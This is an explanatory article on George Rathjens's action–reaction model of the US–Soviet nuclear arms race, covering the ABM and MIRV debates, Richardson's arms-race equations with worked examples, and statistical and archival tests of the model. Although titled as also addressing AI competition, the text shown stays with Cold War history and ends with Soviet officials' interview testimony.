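# Rathjens's action–reaction model of arms races and its application to AI competition

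## What did Rathjens mean by action and reaction?

According to the action–reaction model of arms races, each side's weapons programs are largely responses to the other's actual or expected programs. George Rathjens, an American defence analyst, set out the model in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, an article in the April 1969 issue of Scientific American. He was writing about the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, and thought recent decisions on both sides could upset a stable balance and leave both countries less secure. People now use the same idea to discuss competition in artificial intelligence.

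Rathjens trained as a physical chemist and taught at Columbia before he moved into weapons analysis. He worked for the Pentagon's evaluation group, the White House science staff, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (as deputy director) and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so he knew both the people who built weapons and the people who tried to limit them. By 1969 he was a visiting professor of political science at MIT and spent much of his time testifying before congressional committees. IEEE Spectrum (1969) called him a sort of "field marshal" for the opposition to missile defence. That August the magazine printed a talk he had given to the American Physical Society, noting that much of the material also appears in the April article. He explained the argument step by step in the talk and returned to it in *The Future of the Strategic Arms Race and the Next Steps for Its Control*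 (1972), a paper for a conference in Geneva.

### Deterrence and the ABM dispute

Neither superpower could stop a nuclear attack in the 1960s, so each relied on the threat of retaliation to deter one. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) said the United States must be able to absorb a surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. He called this assured destruction. On this view, the danger is a first strike, an attack that destroys a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, because a country that could carry one out would not have to fear retaliation.

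The American forces were already huge. McNamara counted 1,000 land-based Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 656 missile launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 bombers. Rathjens estimated in 1969 that the United States could deliver about 4,000 warheads, and that 400 of them would destroy three quarters of Soviet industry and some 30% of the population. McNamara's estimate for 400 was half the industry and over a third of the people, but the difference hardly matters when the United States could deliver ten times that many. The Soviet missile force was smaller but growing fast. Each country could kill about 120 million people in the other, which Rathjens thought was close enough to parity.

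An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming missiles. The Soviet Union was building one around Moscow, and many in Washington wanted an American one. McNamara opposed this, arguing in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the Soviet Union would have to respond by enlarging its offensive force, so an attack would be no less likely and hardly less destructive. According to the State Department, he expected that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. In June 1967 he made his case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused; he maintained that the Moscow defences saved lives and didn't cause arms races.

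McNamara gave the idea its name in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He told an audience of editors and publishers that each country influences the other's plans regardless of intent, and that even "realistically potential actions" on one side trigger reactions on the other. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race," he said, in a passage reprinted in Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). In the same speech, he announced a light ABM system against China but rejected a heavy nationwide one, because the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it (U.S. Department of Defense press release, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

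The light system became Sentinel. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used nearly the same equipment but was meant mainly to protect Minuteman silos from Soviet missiles. Rathjens opposed both. The Senate let Safeguard go ahead that August, defeating an amendment against it by 51 votes to 49.

McNamara also told his San Francisco audience that security depends on assuming a "worst plausible case" about the rival. This advice is awkward in a speech against arms races, because if both countries follow it, each arms against a rival stronger than the one it actually faces, and the rival then has to plan against those extra arms. Rathjens's mechanism is more or less an elaboration of that problem.

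### From one defence to thousands of warheads

Rathjens opened the IEEE Spectrum talk by claiming that each side bases its decisions about strategic forces largely on what the other does, or on what it fears the other might do. The fear matters more. Around 1960 Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles, and the United States was soon building one Minuteman missile a day. Sentinel was a response to Chinese ICBMs that nobody expected before about 1975, and Safeguard was a response to a threat that the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile, might pose by about the same time.

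Countries react to weapons that don't exist yet because a response takes years to build. Suppose one country starts building a defence around its capital. If its rival waits until the defence is finished and its quality is clear, the rival may spend several years with missiles that can't get through. So the rival has to decide early, based on a forecast. That forecast will be pessimistic, because planners are conservative and have a lot to lose from underestimating the defence.

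ABM systems made forecasting especially hard. Rathjens spent much of the talk on this, partly because he was tired of hearing in congressional hearings that a country able to build Apollo could build an ABM. The Apollo engineers chose their launch time and could stop the countdown if they needed to check something. An ABM has to work whenever the attacker chooses to strike, against the attacker's choice of decoys and jamming, and amid many nuclear explosions that no test can reproduce. It also has to be almost perfect, because a single warhead destroys a city, whereas a retaliatory force does its job if 30 or 40% of it survives. Estimates of Sentinel's performance therefore varied widely. Defense Department officials said it could prevent any damage from a Chinese attack. The physicist Hans Bethe thought decoys could easily overwhelm it, and Rathjens saw a substantial chance that it would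 fail completely the first time it was needed.

The attacker's planners use worst-case analysis, which means they plan against the strongest force the rival might plausibly have, not the most likely one. The physicist Herbert York described the effect to a House subcommittee that June. In *York Testifies on ABM*, York (1969) predicted that Soviet analysts would assume Safeguard worked, while American analysts would assume it didn't. Each side would then build more, the Soviet Union to get through the defence and the United States to make up for its failings.

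A hypothetical example shows how large the error can get. Suppose a country needs 200 warheads to reach their targets, and its rival's new defence will probably stop 20% of the warheads it faces but might stop 75%. To land R warheads through a defence that stops a fraction p, the attacker must send R/(1 − p), which is 250 warheads at 20% and 800 at 75%.

| The defence stops | Warheads to send so that 200 arrive | Warheads that arrive if it really stops 20% |
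|---|---|---|
| 20% (the likely case) | 250 | 200 |
| 75% (the worst case) | 800 | 640 |

A cautious planner buys 800 warheads. If the defence then performs as expected, 640 arrive, more than three times the number needed. If the planner had feared a defence that stops 90% of warheads, the order would have been for 2,000. A small increase in the defence's assumed effectiveness adds far more warheads to the order when that assumption is already high than when it is low.

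Rathjens thought the United States had done something similar, on a bigger scale, in response to the Soviet defence of Moscow, which had 67 interceptors. An attacker can almost certainly beat such a defence by sending one warhead for each interceptor and then sending more, so 67 warheads would exhaust it. The United States had the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which puts several warheads on one missile and sends each to a different target. A Poseidon submarine with MIRVs on its missiles would carry about 160 warheads, so less than half its load would be enough. Converting one Polaris submarine to Poseidon cost around $100 million, while the defence itself cost perhaps $500 million to $1 billion. The United States was converting 31 submarines and also putting MIRVs on a large part of the Minuteman force. The submarines alone would carry about 4,960 warheads, or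 74 for every interceptor in Moscow. Rathjens called this an overreaction of two orders of magnitude (about a hundredfold) and thought Moscow would probably suffer worse in a war than if it had never had a defence.

That is only half a cycle, because the warheads one side buys to get through a defence can also threaten the other side's missiles. If the defending country in the invented example keeps its own missiles in 300 silos outside the area it defends, a rival with 250 warheads can't target them all, but a rival with 800 can aim two at every silo and have 200 left. The defending country can't tell from the warheads whether its rival bought them out of worry over the defence or for a first strike.

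In 1969 American warheads weren't yet accurate enough to destroy missile silos reliably. York (1970), in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control*, told the Senate why a careful Russian planner would have to assume that they would become so. The usual figure for American accuracy was about a quarter of a mile. At an eighth of a mile, a Minuteman MIRV warhead would have a 95% chance of destroying a typical silo, and missile accuracy relative to range had already improved 400-fold in 25 years. American officials described their own MIRVs as harmless but saw the multiple warheads on the Soviet SS-9 as a possible preparation for attack, and they wanted the Safeguard ABM system to protect Minuteman from them. York could therefore trace a full cycle of action and reaction, in which the Soviet ABM led to American MIRVs, then to Soviet multiple warheads, and then to an American ABM.

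### How much of this was reaction?

York's testimony suggests that the model explains the decision to deploy MIRVs better than it explains their invention. He said that the early work on them owed little to Soviet provocation. American missile designers and American ABM designers had been setting each other problems since the late 1950s, and independently aimed warheads were one of the solutions, attractive partly because they let engineers show what they could do. In York's account, the Soviet ABM became important later, when the United States decided around 1965 to deploy what it had already invented.

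The evidence for Soviet reactions was thinner, and Rathjens admitted that it was more debatable. He relied mostly on timing. SS-9 production sped up, and tests of multiple warheads followed, at about the time of the Sentinel decision and the pressure to expand it. An expensive Soviet air defence network seemed to fit the dates of an American bomber, the B-70. But the timing could have been the same if Soviet planners had wanted these programs anyway. And if a country can react to what it fears as well as to what its rival has done, it's hard to think of a weapons program that wouldn't count as a reaction. This may be why the strategist Albert Wohlstetter later called the idea a "portentous tautology".

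By the time of his 1972 paper, Rathjens had come to suspect that Soviet leaders worried less about an American first strike than Americans did about a Soviet one. This weakens the link between American MIRVs and the Soviet response but does not eliminate it. He also thought Soviet leaders found any kind of inferiority hard to accept, and a country can match its rival's warheads for that reason alone.

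Rathjens saw that weapons programs didn't shrink when the threat did, as they should if they were purely responses to the rival's programs. In the equations that Lewis Fry Richardson had written for arms races decades earlier, the pressure to arm eases when the rival's arms fall. But Sentinel went ahead in 1968 after revised intelligence indicated that the Chinese missiles weren't coming on schedule, and the MIRV program continued at full speed although work on the Soviet ABM had halted. Rathjens called this a tragedy of the process without really explaining it. McNamara had spoken in San Francisco of a "mad momentum" in new nuclear weapons, with pressure from many directions to buy whatever works. That sounds right, but it describes a force inside one country that doesn't depend on the other side's behaviour.

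### Breaking the chain

Rathjens wanted a freeze. He told the physicists that the American position was very good, with better submarines and bombers than the Soviet Union had, and that waiting would only make it worse. He also thought the Soviet leaders might at last talk seriously, now that they were near parity. A freeze in the spring of 1969 would have prevented Safeguard and kept most of the planned MIRVs off the missiles. The American force would have stayed at around 4,000 warheads instead of growing to 10,000.

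The case for giving up ABM and MIRV in particular follows from the mechanism. In the Scientific American article, as Krepon quotes it, Rathjens called less uncertainty about the adversary "a sine qua non to curtailing the arms race". ABM and MIRV added most to that uncertainty, because nobody knew how well an ABM would work or could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. If there were no defence in the invented example, the planner who needs 200 warheads to arrive would send 200 and wouldn't have to guess how many would get through. The best argument for MIRVs would also disappear, and with it the extra warheads that frightened the other side. In 1972 Rathjens added that limits on offensive missiles wouldn't last without limits on defences, because a country that saw its rival building a serious defence would sooner or later cheat or pull out.

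Rathjens applied the argument to limited defences too. Safeguard used radars and interceptors designed to defend cities, so he thought the Soviet Union would have to treat it as a head start on a full national defence. McNamara had given the Soviets grounds to do so when he said in a press briefing that a separate organisation would continue research into protecting cities against large-scale attacks (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025). Rathjens did think Safeguard less provocative than Sentinel, and he granted that silos are far easier to defend than cities, since a silo can survive a near miss and a deterrent can still work after losing a good part of its missiles. He still opposed Safeguard, partly because it would cost at least $25 million for each ICBM it saved, when a new one cost about $4 million.

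Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who argued the other side that evening, thought the model failed at its first step, the Soviet reaction to an American missile defence. For $15–25 billion, he said, the United States could cut its deaths in an all-out war from over 100 million to perhaps 20 million. The Soviet Union could raise the figure to 40 million by spending a quarter as much. Raising it back above 100 million would cost about as much as the defence itself, and Brennan doubted that Soviet leaders would do this, because they had always strongly preferred to spend on defence. Rathjens agreed that if the Soviet Union wouldn't react, most of the arguments against a large ABM system would disappear.

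In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited ABM systems but not MIRVs. Writing that summer, Rathjens was already worried that arms talks could also intensify the race. Nixon's officials had been unable to make a convincing military case for Safeguard, so they had told Congress that they needed it to bargain with. They were now saying the same about a new bomber and a new missile submarine. Rathjens thought that programs funded for this reason gain supporters and may be hard to stop once the bargaining is over.

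## How do Richardson's equations describe an arms race?

Rathjens's chain of reactions could die out after a few rounds or grow without limit, and you can't determine which from a verbal argument. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, had worked out a condition that separates the two cases decades earlier. He was a Quaker who resigned his post in 1916 to drive ambulances in France. While there, he began writing equations for the causes of war, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. His book on arms races, *Arms and Insecurity*, came out on microfilm in the 1940s and reached a wider audience only in 1960, after his death.

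### The two equations

The Richardson model is a pair of differential equations, which describe how fast each side's arms are changing:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

In these equations, x is the first side's arms, y is the second side's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x is growing. The term ky is the first side's reaction to its rival. The reaction coefficient k measures how strongly the first side responds to each unit of the rival's arms, and l is the second side's reaction coefficient. The term −αx represents how much the cost of the first side's own arms slows its buildup. The first side's fatigue coefficient is α, and the second side's is β. The grievance terms g and h are constant pressures that don't depend on either side's arms. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, described them as feelings about the treaty situation. A side's grievance term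 is negative when that side is content.

Richardson didn't think statesmen were as mechanical as his equations imply. He called the treatment a caricature, and in his book he said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

If both sides scrap all their arms, x and y are zero, but dx/dt still equals g and dy/dt still equals h. Two countries with grievances will therefore start rearming straight away.

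### When does a race settle?

The race is at rest when both rates of change are zero, which means αx = ky + g and βy = lx + h. The second of these gives y = (lx + h)/β. Putting that into the first and multiplying through by β gives (αβ − kl)x = βg + kh. The balance point is therefore

x* = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl)

y* = (αh + lg)/(αβ − kl)

as long as αβ and kl are not equal.

A balance point is only useful if arms move towards it. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from the balance point. The grievance terms cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. The solutions are sums of terms that change as e^(λt), where λ is a root of

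λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0

This equation always has two real roots. Their sum, −(α + β), is negative, and their product is αβ − kl. If αβ is greater than kl, the roots have the same sign, so both must be negative, and X and Y shrink toward zero. If αβ is smaller than kl, one root is positive and the distance from balance grows, except from certain exact starting points. The race therefore settles if the product of the two sides' fatigue coefficients is greater than the product of their reaction coefficients, and runs away if it is smaller.

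Suppose α = β = 1 and g = h = 10, with arms measured in billions of dollars a year. If neither side reacted to the other, each would settle at 10. Now suppose k = l = 0.5. A side that sees its rival at 10 wants 10 for its own reasons and another 5 in response, making 15. The rival sees 15 and wants 17.5, and so on until both settle at 20.

| k | l | g | h | First side settles at | Second side settles at |
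|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 10 | 10 | never settles | never settles |

If the first side's grievance falls from 10 to 4, its own arms eventually fall by 8 and its rival's, in response, by 4. The rival cuts more slowly. After a year, the first side has cut about 3.9 of its 8, and the rival only about 0.8 of its 4. A government that judged the policy at that point might well conclude that restraint doesn't work.

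If l = 0, the second side stays at 10 whatever the first does, so the first cannot influence its rival's arms level. Donald Brennan came close to assuming this in his case for missile defence.

A stable race can still settle at a high level of arms. With k = l = 0.9, each side settles at 100, ten times what it would have wanted alone. At k = l = 1.2, the formula gives a balance point of −50, and arms move away from it. Two sides that start at 20 reach about 140 each after five years and 467 after ten. The equations put no limit on this growth. Richardson thought such a race could lead to war, though Smith points out that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

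When grievances are negative, the outcome depends on how many arms each side starts with. Suppose k and l are still 1.2 but g = h = −10, so that both sides are content. The balance point is now 50 each, and it is still unstable. If both start at 40, their arms fall to zero in about eight years. If both start at 60, they escalate, although neither has any quarrel with the other. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g and h in his equations) is defensiveness (k and l).

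The runaway result also depends on what each side reacts to. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, describes a variant in which each side responds to the gap between the rival's arms and its own, so the reaction term becomes K(y − x). Richardson called this rivalry, as opposed to fear. This variant is always stable, however large K is, and in the symmetric example both sides settle at 10, the same level they would reach without reacting. Richardson thought rivalry had some effect but rejected it as a full account because arms races do occur. That argument is weak if the races could have had another cause. The distinction matters for the Cold War because Rathjens suspected that the Soviet Union only wanted to avoid inferiority, which is closer to this variant than to the original.

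### The budgets of 1909–13

Richardson tested the model on the four continental powers that went to war in 1914, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. To account for negative arms, Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, first redefined x as threats minus co-operation, so that x is negative when trade, travel and correspondence outweigh the threats. In practice, he subtracted a constant for co-operation from each alliance's defence budget (U for one, V for the other).

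The alliances were similar in size, so he assumed k = l and α = β. Adding the two equations then gives

d(U + V)/dt = (k − α)(U + V) + a constant

If this is right, a plot of the yearly rise in total spending against the total itself should be a straight line with slope k − α. Adding up the national budgets by alliance gives these figures, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Gap between alliances |
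|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 51.3 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 44.4 |

Five budgets give four yearly rises of £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. Plotted against the average total for each pair of years, they all lie within £1 million of a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. This slope is k − α, and because it is positive, reaction outweighs fatigue and the race is unstable. The line reaches zero growth at a total of about £194 million, which Richardson read as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, so on his account they had only just passed that amount.

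Richardson was "incredulous" at the fit. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), he placed the foreign politics of the time somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

The straight-line fit shows less than it seems to. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so four points are a weak test of it. Any total that grows exponentially above a fixed base will also give a straight line, whatever makes it grow. Smith notes that the same curve could come from arms industries inside each country, or from two sides responding to a third, without the two sides reacting to each other. Richardson's four powers also leave out Britain, although it was building warships against Germany and had a policy of matching the next two largest navies combined.

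Adding the alliances together also hides who responded to whom. Subtracting one equation from the other, under the same assumptions, gives a prediction about the gap between them:

d(U − V)/dt = −(k + α)(U − V) + a constant

The gap should grow more slowly as it widens, but between 1909 and 1912 it grew faster each year, by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6. It shrank only in 1913, when Germany raised its budget by £27 million. Germany's increase could well have been a reaction to earlier French and Russian increases, but it doesn't look like the steady, symmetrical process that Richardson assumed. Giving each alliance its own coefficients might improve the fit, but it would mean estimating three numbers for each alliance from four yearly changes.

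So the test is consistent with a runaway race but is weak evidence that reaction caused the race. Economists and political scientists later ran more demanding tests on Cold War and other data.

### Richardson's sides and Rathjens's planners

Smith describes the Richardson model as an action-reaction process, and some economists call any equations of that kind Richardson models. There is no clear evidence that Rathjens was restating Richardson's equations in words, although he could have been, since Richardson's book had been available for nine years by 1969. Rathjens didn't mention Richardson when he listed the forces behind the arms race in his 1972 Geneva paper, and his 1969 phrase, "action-reaction chains", is close to the one McNamara had made famous two years earlier.

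Another difference is that Richardson's sides respond to the arms their rival has now, while Rathjens's planners respond to forecasts, as the United States did with Sentinel. In Richardson's equations, if y is zero, so is ky, and the first side has nothing to react to. One could redefine y as the arms a side expects its rival to have, but the model would then need another equation for how expectations form, which Rathjens thought caused most of the trouble.

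Richardson's equations can express some of Rathjens's argument. Suppose both sides in the worked example, with k = l = 0.5, plan as though the rival had twice the arms it really has. Each reaction coefficient is then effectively 1, so αβ equals the product of the effective coefficients and there is no balance point. Two equal sides each add 10 a year indefinitely, whereas with accurate estimates they would settle at 20. McNamara favoured a margin of this size in December 1962, when he told President Kennedy that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces "and double it and buy it", according to a transcript quoted by Arms Control Wonk.

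Uncertainty needn't have this effect, though. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) modelled two countries that divide their resources between arms and other uses. Neither country knows exactly how effective weapons will be, and weapons take effect only after a delay, but the model still has a stable equilibrium. The trouble in Rathjens's account comes from worst-case analysis, in which each side consistently responds to uncertainty by assuming the worst about its rival. A more recent paper, *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025), is closer to his concern because it tracks each side's true strength separately from its estimated strength.

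The form of the reaction is harder to express in Richardson's equations, which contain one quantity for each side and represent a reaction as an increase in it. In Rathjens's main example, the United States answered Soviet interceptors by putting MIRVs on existing launchers. Barnaby, Haagerup and colleagues (1972), in *European Security, SALT, and U.S.-European Relations*, still counted 656 missile launchers on American submarines, the same number as in 1967, although the Navy was by then installing MIRVs. There was therefore no reaction if x stands for launchers, but a very large one if it stands for warheads.

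Smith thinks x and y can cover such cases. They could stand for missile accuracy, or for two different things, as in the competition between castle designers and siege-engine builders. This makes the model flexible but also hard to refute, because a researcher who finds no reaction in one measure can always try another. Richardson meant α to represent fatigue, but it could also represent how quickly a country moves towards the force it wants, or how slowly its bureaucracy works.

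Rathjens and Richardson also differ on what a country needs to react to. In Richardson's equations, every extra unit of the rival's arms adds the same pressure. In 1972 Rathjens set out the idea of nuclear sufficiency, which holds that once a country can certainly inflict unacceptable damage, it has no use for more weapons and needn't worry when its rival builds more. A country that believed this would react to defences and to threats against its retaliatory force, but hardly at all to the rival's total. A single reaction coefficient can't represent both responses. Rathjens thought the Nixon administration had rejected sufficiency, so American policy in 1972, as he described it, was in this respect closer to Richardson's equations than the policy he advised.

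Because of these differences, different evidence would count against each account. Defence budgets that don't follow Richardson's equations would count against his account, but not necessarily against Rathjens's, because the planners Rathjens describes may change what they buy without spending much more. His account would be undermined if records showed that governments had chosen their weapons first and found a foreign threat to justify them afterwards. Governments could have done this even if two countries' budgets rose together along a perfectly straight line.

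## Did the United States and the Soviet Union arm in reaction to each other?

People who think the United States and the Soviet Union armed in reaction to each other tend to believe that planners overestimated the rival, that each side's forces grew as the other's did, and that each side would have held back if the other had. Some of these beliefs can be true and others false. For instance, a country can react strongly to a rival it has underestimated, and two countries can build up their forces together even if neither would stop if the other did.

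### Did planners exaggerate the threat?

The missile gap gave Americans good reason to think they exaggerated Soviet strength. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) recounts that a 1957 estimate forecast 1,000 Soviet delivery vehicles by mid-1961, but overhead reconnaissance gradually revealed a small and primitive force.

Wohlstetter (1977), in *Racing Forward?*, tested whether the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces. He found 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the Defense Secretaries' annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and compared them with what the Soviet Union actually deployed. He chose these forecasts because they were specific enough to check and because the Secretaries used them to justify their own programs. The midpoint of the forecast range was too high in only two of the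 51 cases, and the top of the range reached the true figure in only nine. In January 1964 McNamara warned Congress that the United States had consistently overestimated Soviet ICBMs, but the midpoint of the forecast he then gave for 1967 was 120 silos too low.

The analyst Michael Nacht replied that the forecasts had improved over time. Wohlstetter answered with an imaginary forecaster who predicts every year that the rival will add 10 missiles, while the rival adds 100. In the first year the forecast is 10 and the actual total is 100. In the tenth year the forecast is 910 and the actual total is 1,000, so the forecast appears 91% accurate even though the forecaster still expects only a tenth of what the rival adds each year. When Wohlstetter excluded silos that were already finished or under construction, the American forecasts averaged about a third of what the Soviet Union went on to build,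 and they got worse during the 1960s. He suspected that analysts were overcorrecting for the missile gap, and that many assumed the Soviet Union wanted only a couple of hundred missiles to deter an attack.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two arms-control specialists, objected that nobody thought overestimation was invariable. Wohlstetter then quoted an earlier piece in which Stone had written that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat".

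This is strong evidence against a general habit of overestimating, at least for numbers of launchers in the 1960s, but it addresses only part of Rathjens's argument. The forecasts begin just after the missile gap, so they largely exclude any overreaction to that scare. They also cover only offensive forces, whereas Rathjens's main example was the American response to Moscow's defences.

American analysts later made large errors in the other direction, overestimating both the accuracy and the number of Soviet warheads. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) checks American estimates of the Soviet missiles deployed in the 1970s and 1980s against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. US intelligence thought that half the warheads from the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220–280 metres of their targets. Soviet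 planners put the figure at 350–400 metres, based on their own flight tests. This difference matters a great deal when the target is a hardened silo. In 1981 US intelligence reported that a Soviet attack could destroy 75–80% of the Minuteman silos it targeted, but Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991. Analysts also expected about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988, while the deployments in Kataev's papers add up to about 6,500.

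These errors contributed to fear of a "window of vulnerability", during which the Soviet Union could threaten the Minuteman force. That fear helped to produce the MX missile, the Trident II and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative. This is close to what Rathjens had described, although the overestimates came after a decade of underestimates.

### Falling budgets and rising warheads

Wohlstetter also denied that the United States had been racing. In 1976 dollars, its spending on strategic forces fell from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976. The 1952 figure is a Korean War peak, but spending was still between $24 billion and $28 billion a year for seven years from 1956. These totals exclude shared overheads such as intelligence and communications, but even with overheads added by the Brookings Institution's method, the 1962 budget was nearly double the 1976 one.

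A long fall in one side's spending rules out the runaway version of the Richardson model, in which both sides' arms keep growing, but not the stable version. If one side starts at 60 and the other at 5 in the earlier example, where both settle at 20, the first cuts while the second builds, even though each is reacting to the other throughout. The stable version has more trouble explaining why Soviet strategic spending seems to have overtaken American spending. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who put Soviet spending at about twice the American level in 1969. The equations can produce that gap only if the two sides differ, for example because the Soviet Union had a larger grievance term.

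Spending is only one way to measure a nuclear force, and the choice of measure changes the answer. These are Wohlstetter's own figures for the United States:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic spending, in 1976 dollars | Fell from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976 |
| Total explosive yield | Fell from a peak two and a half times the 1972 level |
| Area the weapons could destroy | Fell from a peak nearly double the 1972 level |
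| All strategic warheads, including defensive ones | Fell from a 1964 peak about 30% above the 1972 level |
| Offensive warheads only | Rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972 |

Analysts estimate the area a warhead can destroy by raising its yield in megatons to the power of two thirds, because a big explosion wastes much of its energy close to the target. On this measure, eight one-megaton warheads can destroy the same area as two eight-megaton warheads, with half the total yield. Wohlstetter called simply counting warheads an intellectual scandal, since the largest American offensive warhead had about a thousand times the yield of the smallest.

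He had a point if the question is how much of a country the weapons could destroy. But a planner trying to get through a missile defence, or worried about losing silos, has good reason to count warheads. The comparison also stops in 1972, when the United States had only begun to install MIRVs. By the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, its ICBMs alone carried about 2,200 warheads, roughly two per missile.

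In 1958, the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races, in which countries compete in the number of weapons, from qualitative races, in which they compete in new or better kinds. In Wohlstetter's summary, Huntington argued that innovation lets a government respond to a rival by shifting money within its budget instead of spending more. On this view, a qualitative race puts less strain on a country and is less likely to end in war, while a ban on new weapons may lead both sides to build more of the old ones. If that is right, countries can compete intensely even while their military budgets fall.

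Wohlstetter accepted that this kind of competition had occurred and that some of it was reactive. He explained the American shift from gravity bombs to air-launched and ballistic missiles as basically a response to Soviet air defences. But he disputed that the competition had made anyone less safe. Submarines and hardened silos protected the American deterrent, and better controls reduced the risk of accidental war, so he thought Rathjens, York and others were wrong to want to slow innovation in general. MIRVs fit his argument poorly because they threatened the other side's silos.

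### Testing the equations

Most statistical tests of the Richardson model use regression to estimate how much a country's military spending changes with its rival's, after allowing for the country's own past spending and sometimes its national income. In a Richardson race, this estimate, called the reaction coefficient, should be positive for both countries and stable over time. The results for the United States and the Soviet Union were ambiguous and depended heavily on how researchers set up the equations. Smith, who has worked on several of these tests, concludes that evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type is limited.

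Nikolaidou and Smith, in *Arms Race Models Econometric Applications*, describe how researchers turned to regional rivals after the Cold War. India and Pakistan fit the action–reaction model best. Their spending between 1962 and 1997 looked like a stable action–reaction process, but the relationship seemed to break down afterwards, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Sheikh and Aslam also applied the model to the two countries and found positive reaction coefficients on both sides for 1972–2010, even though that period includes the apparent break. They also estimated a negative grievance term for India, which on Richardson's reading would make India the contented party, but this is hard to believe because India fought Pakistan in 1999.

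*The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) reports that intensive investigation had found little evidence of a Richardson-style arms race between Greece and Turkey, even though they seem an obvious case. The paper instead uses a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or low share of military spending.

None of these tests is very powerful. The Cold War provides only about 45 annual observations, from which researchers have to estimate reaction, fatigue and grievance, and perhaps also delays and the effect of income. A country's spending last year predicts its spending this year so well that little variation remains for its rival's spending to explain. The Soviet Union published no credible military budget, so researchers had to use outside estimates, and Smith notes that even the choice of exchange rate can change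 the result.

Measuring warheads instead of spending could even reverse the sign of the estimated American reaction. During the 1960s, Soviet forces grew while American strategic spending fell and the number of American offensive warheads rose. A regression on spending would therefore tend to give the United States a negative reaction coefficient, and one on warheads a positive coefficient.

### Official histories and Soviet testimony

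Documents and interviews are better evidence of why governments bought weapons. In the summer of 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger asked for a history of the strategic competition from 1945 to 1972 (Wainstein, Cremeans et al. 1975, preface). Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe finished the main history in 1981, using highly classified records. According to *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer 2023), May, Steinbruner and Wolfe found that each side responded slowly and selectively, and that budgets, technology and the preferences of military organisations shaped its responses. In an earlier RAND study, Wolfe and Fritz Ermarth had concluded that the responses were too varied to fit any general model.

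In the passage that Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, the official history rejects the idea that either country armed "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other, but it also describes "complex patterns of mutual influence". Critics of the action–reaction model often cite the history as a refutation, but Rathjens could easily have agreed with this passage, since his planners act on forecasts and their weapons arrive years later. The RAND finding is more of a problem for him, because a mechanism that works differently each time doesn't help much in predicting the next response.

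Evidence from the Soviet side was scarce until the country was collapsing. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure Over Decades* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises a study completed for the Pentagon in 1995, for which John Hines and two colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials. The interviewees said that the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, including some they didn't want. Design bureaus competed to produce different ICBMs for the same mission, and industry officials objected that proposed missile cuts would cause unemployment. Leonid Brezhnev's failing health left nobody at the top who could overrule the industry.

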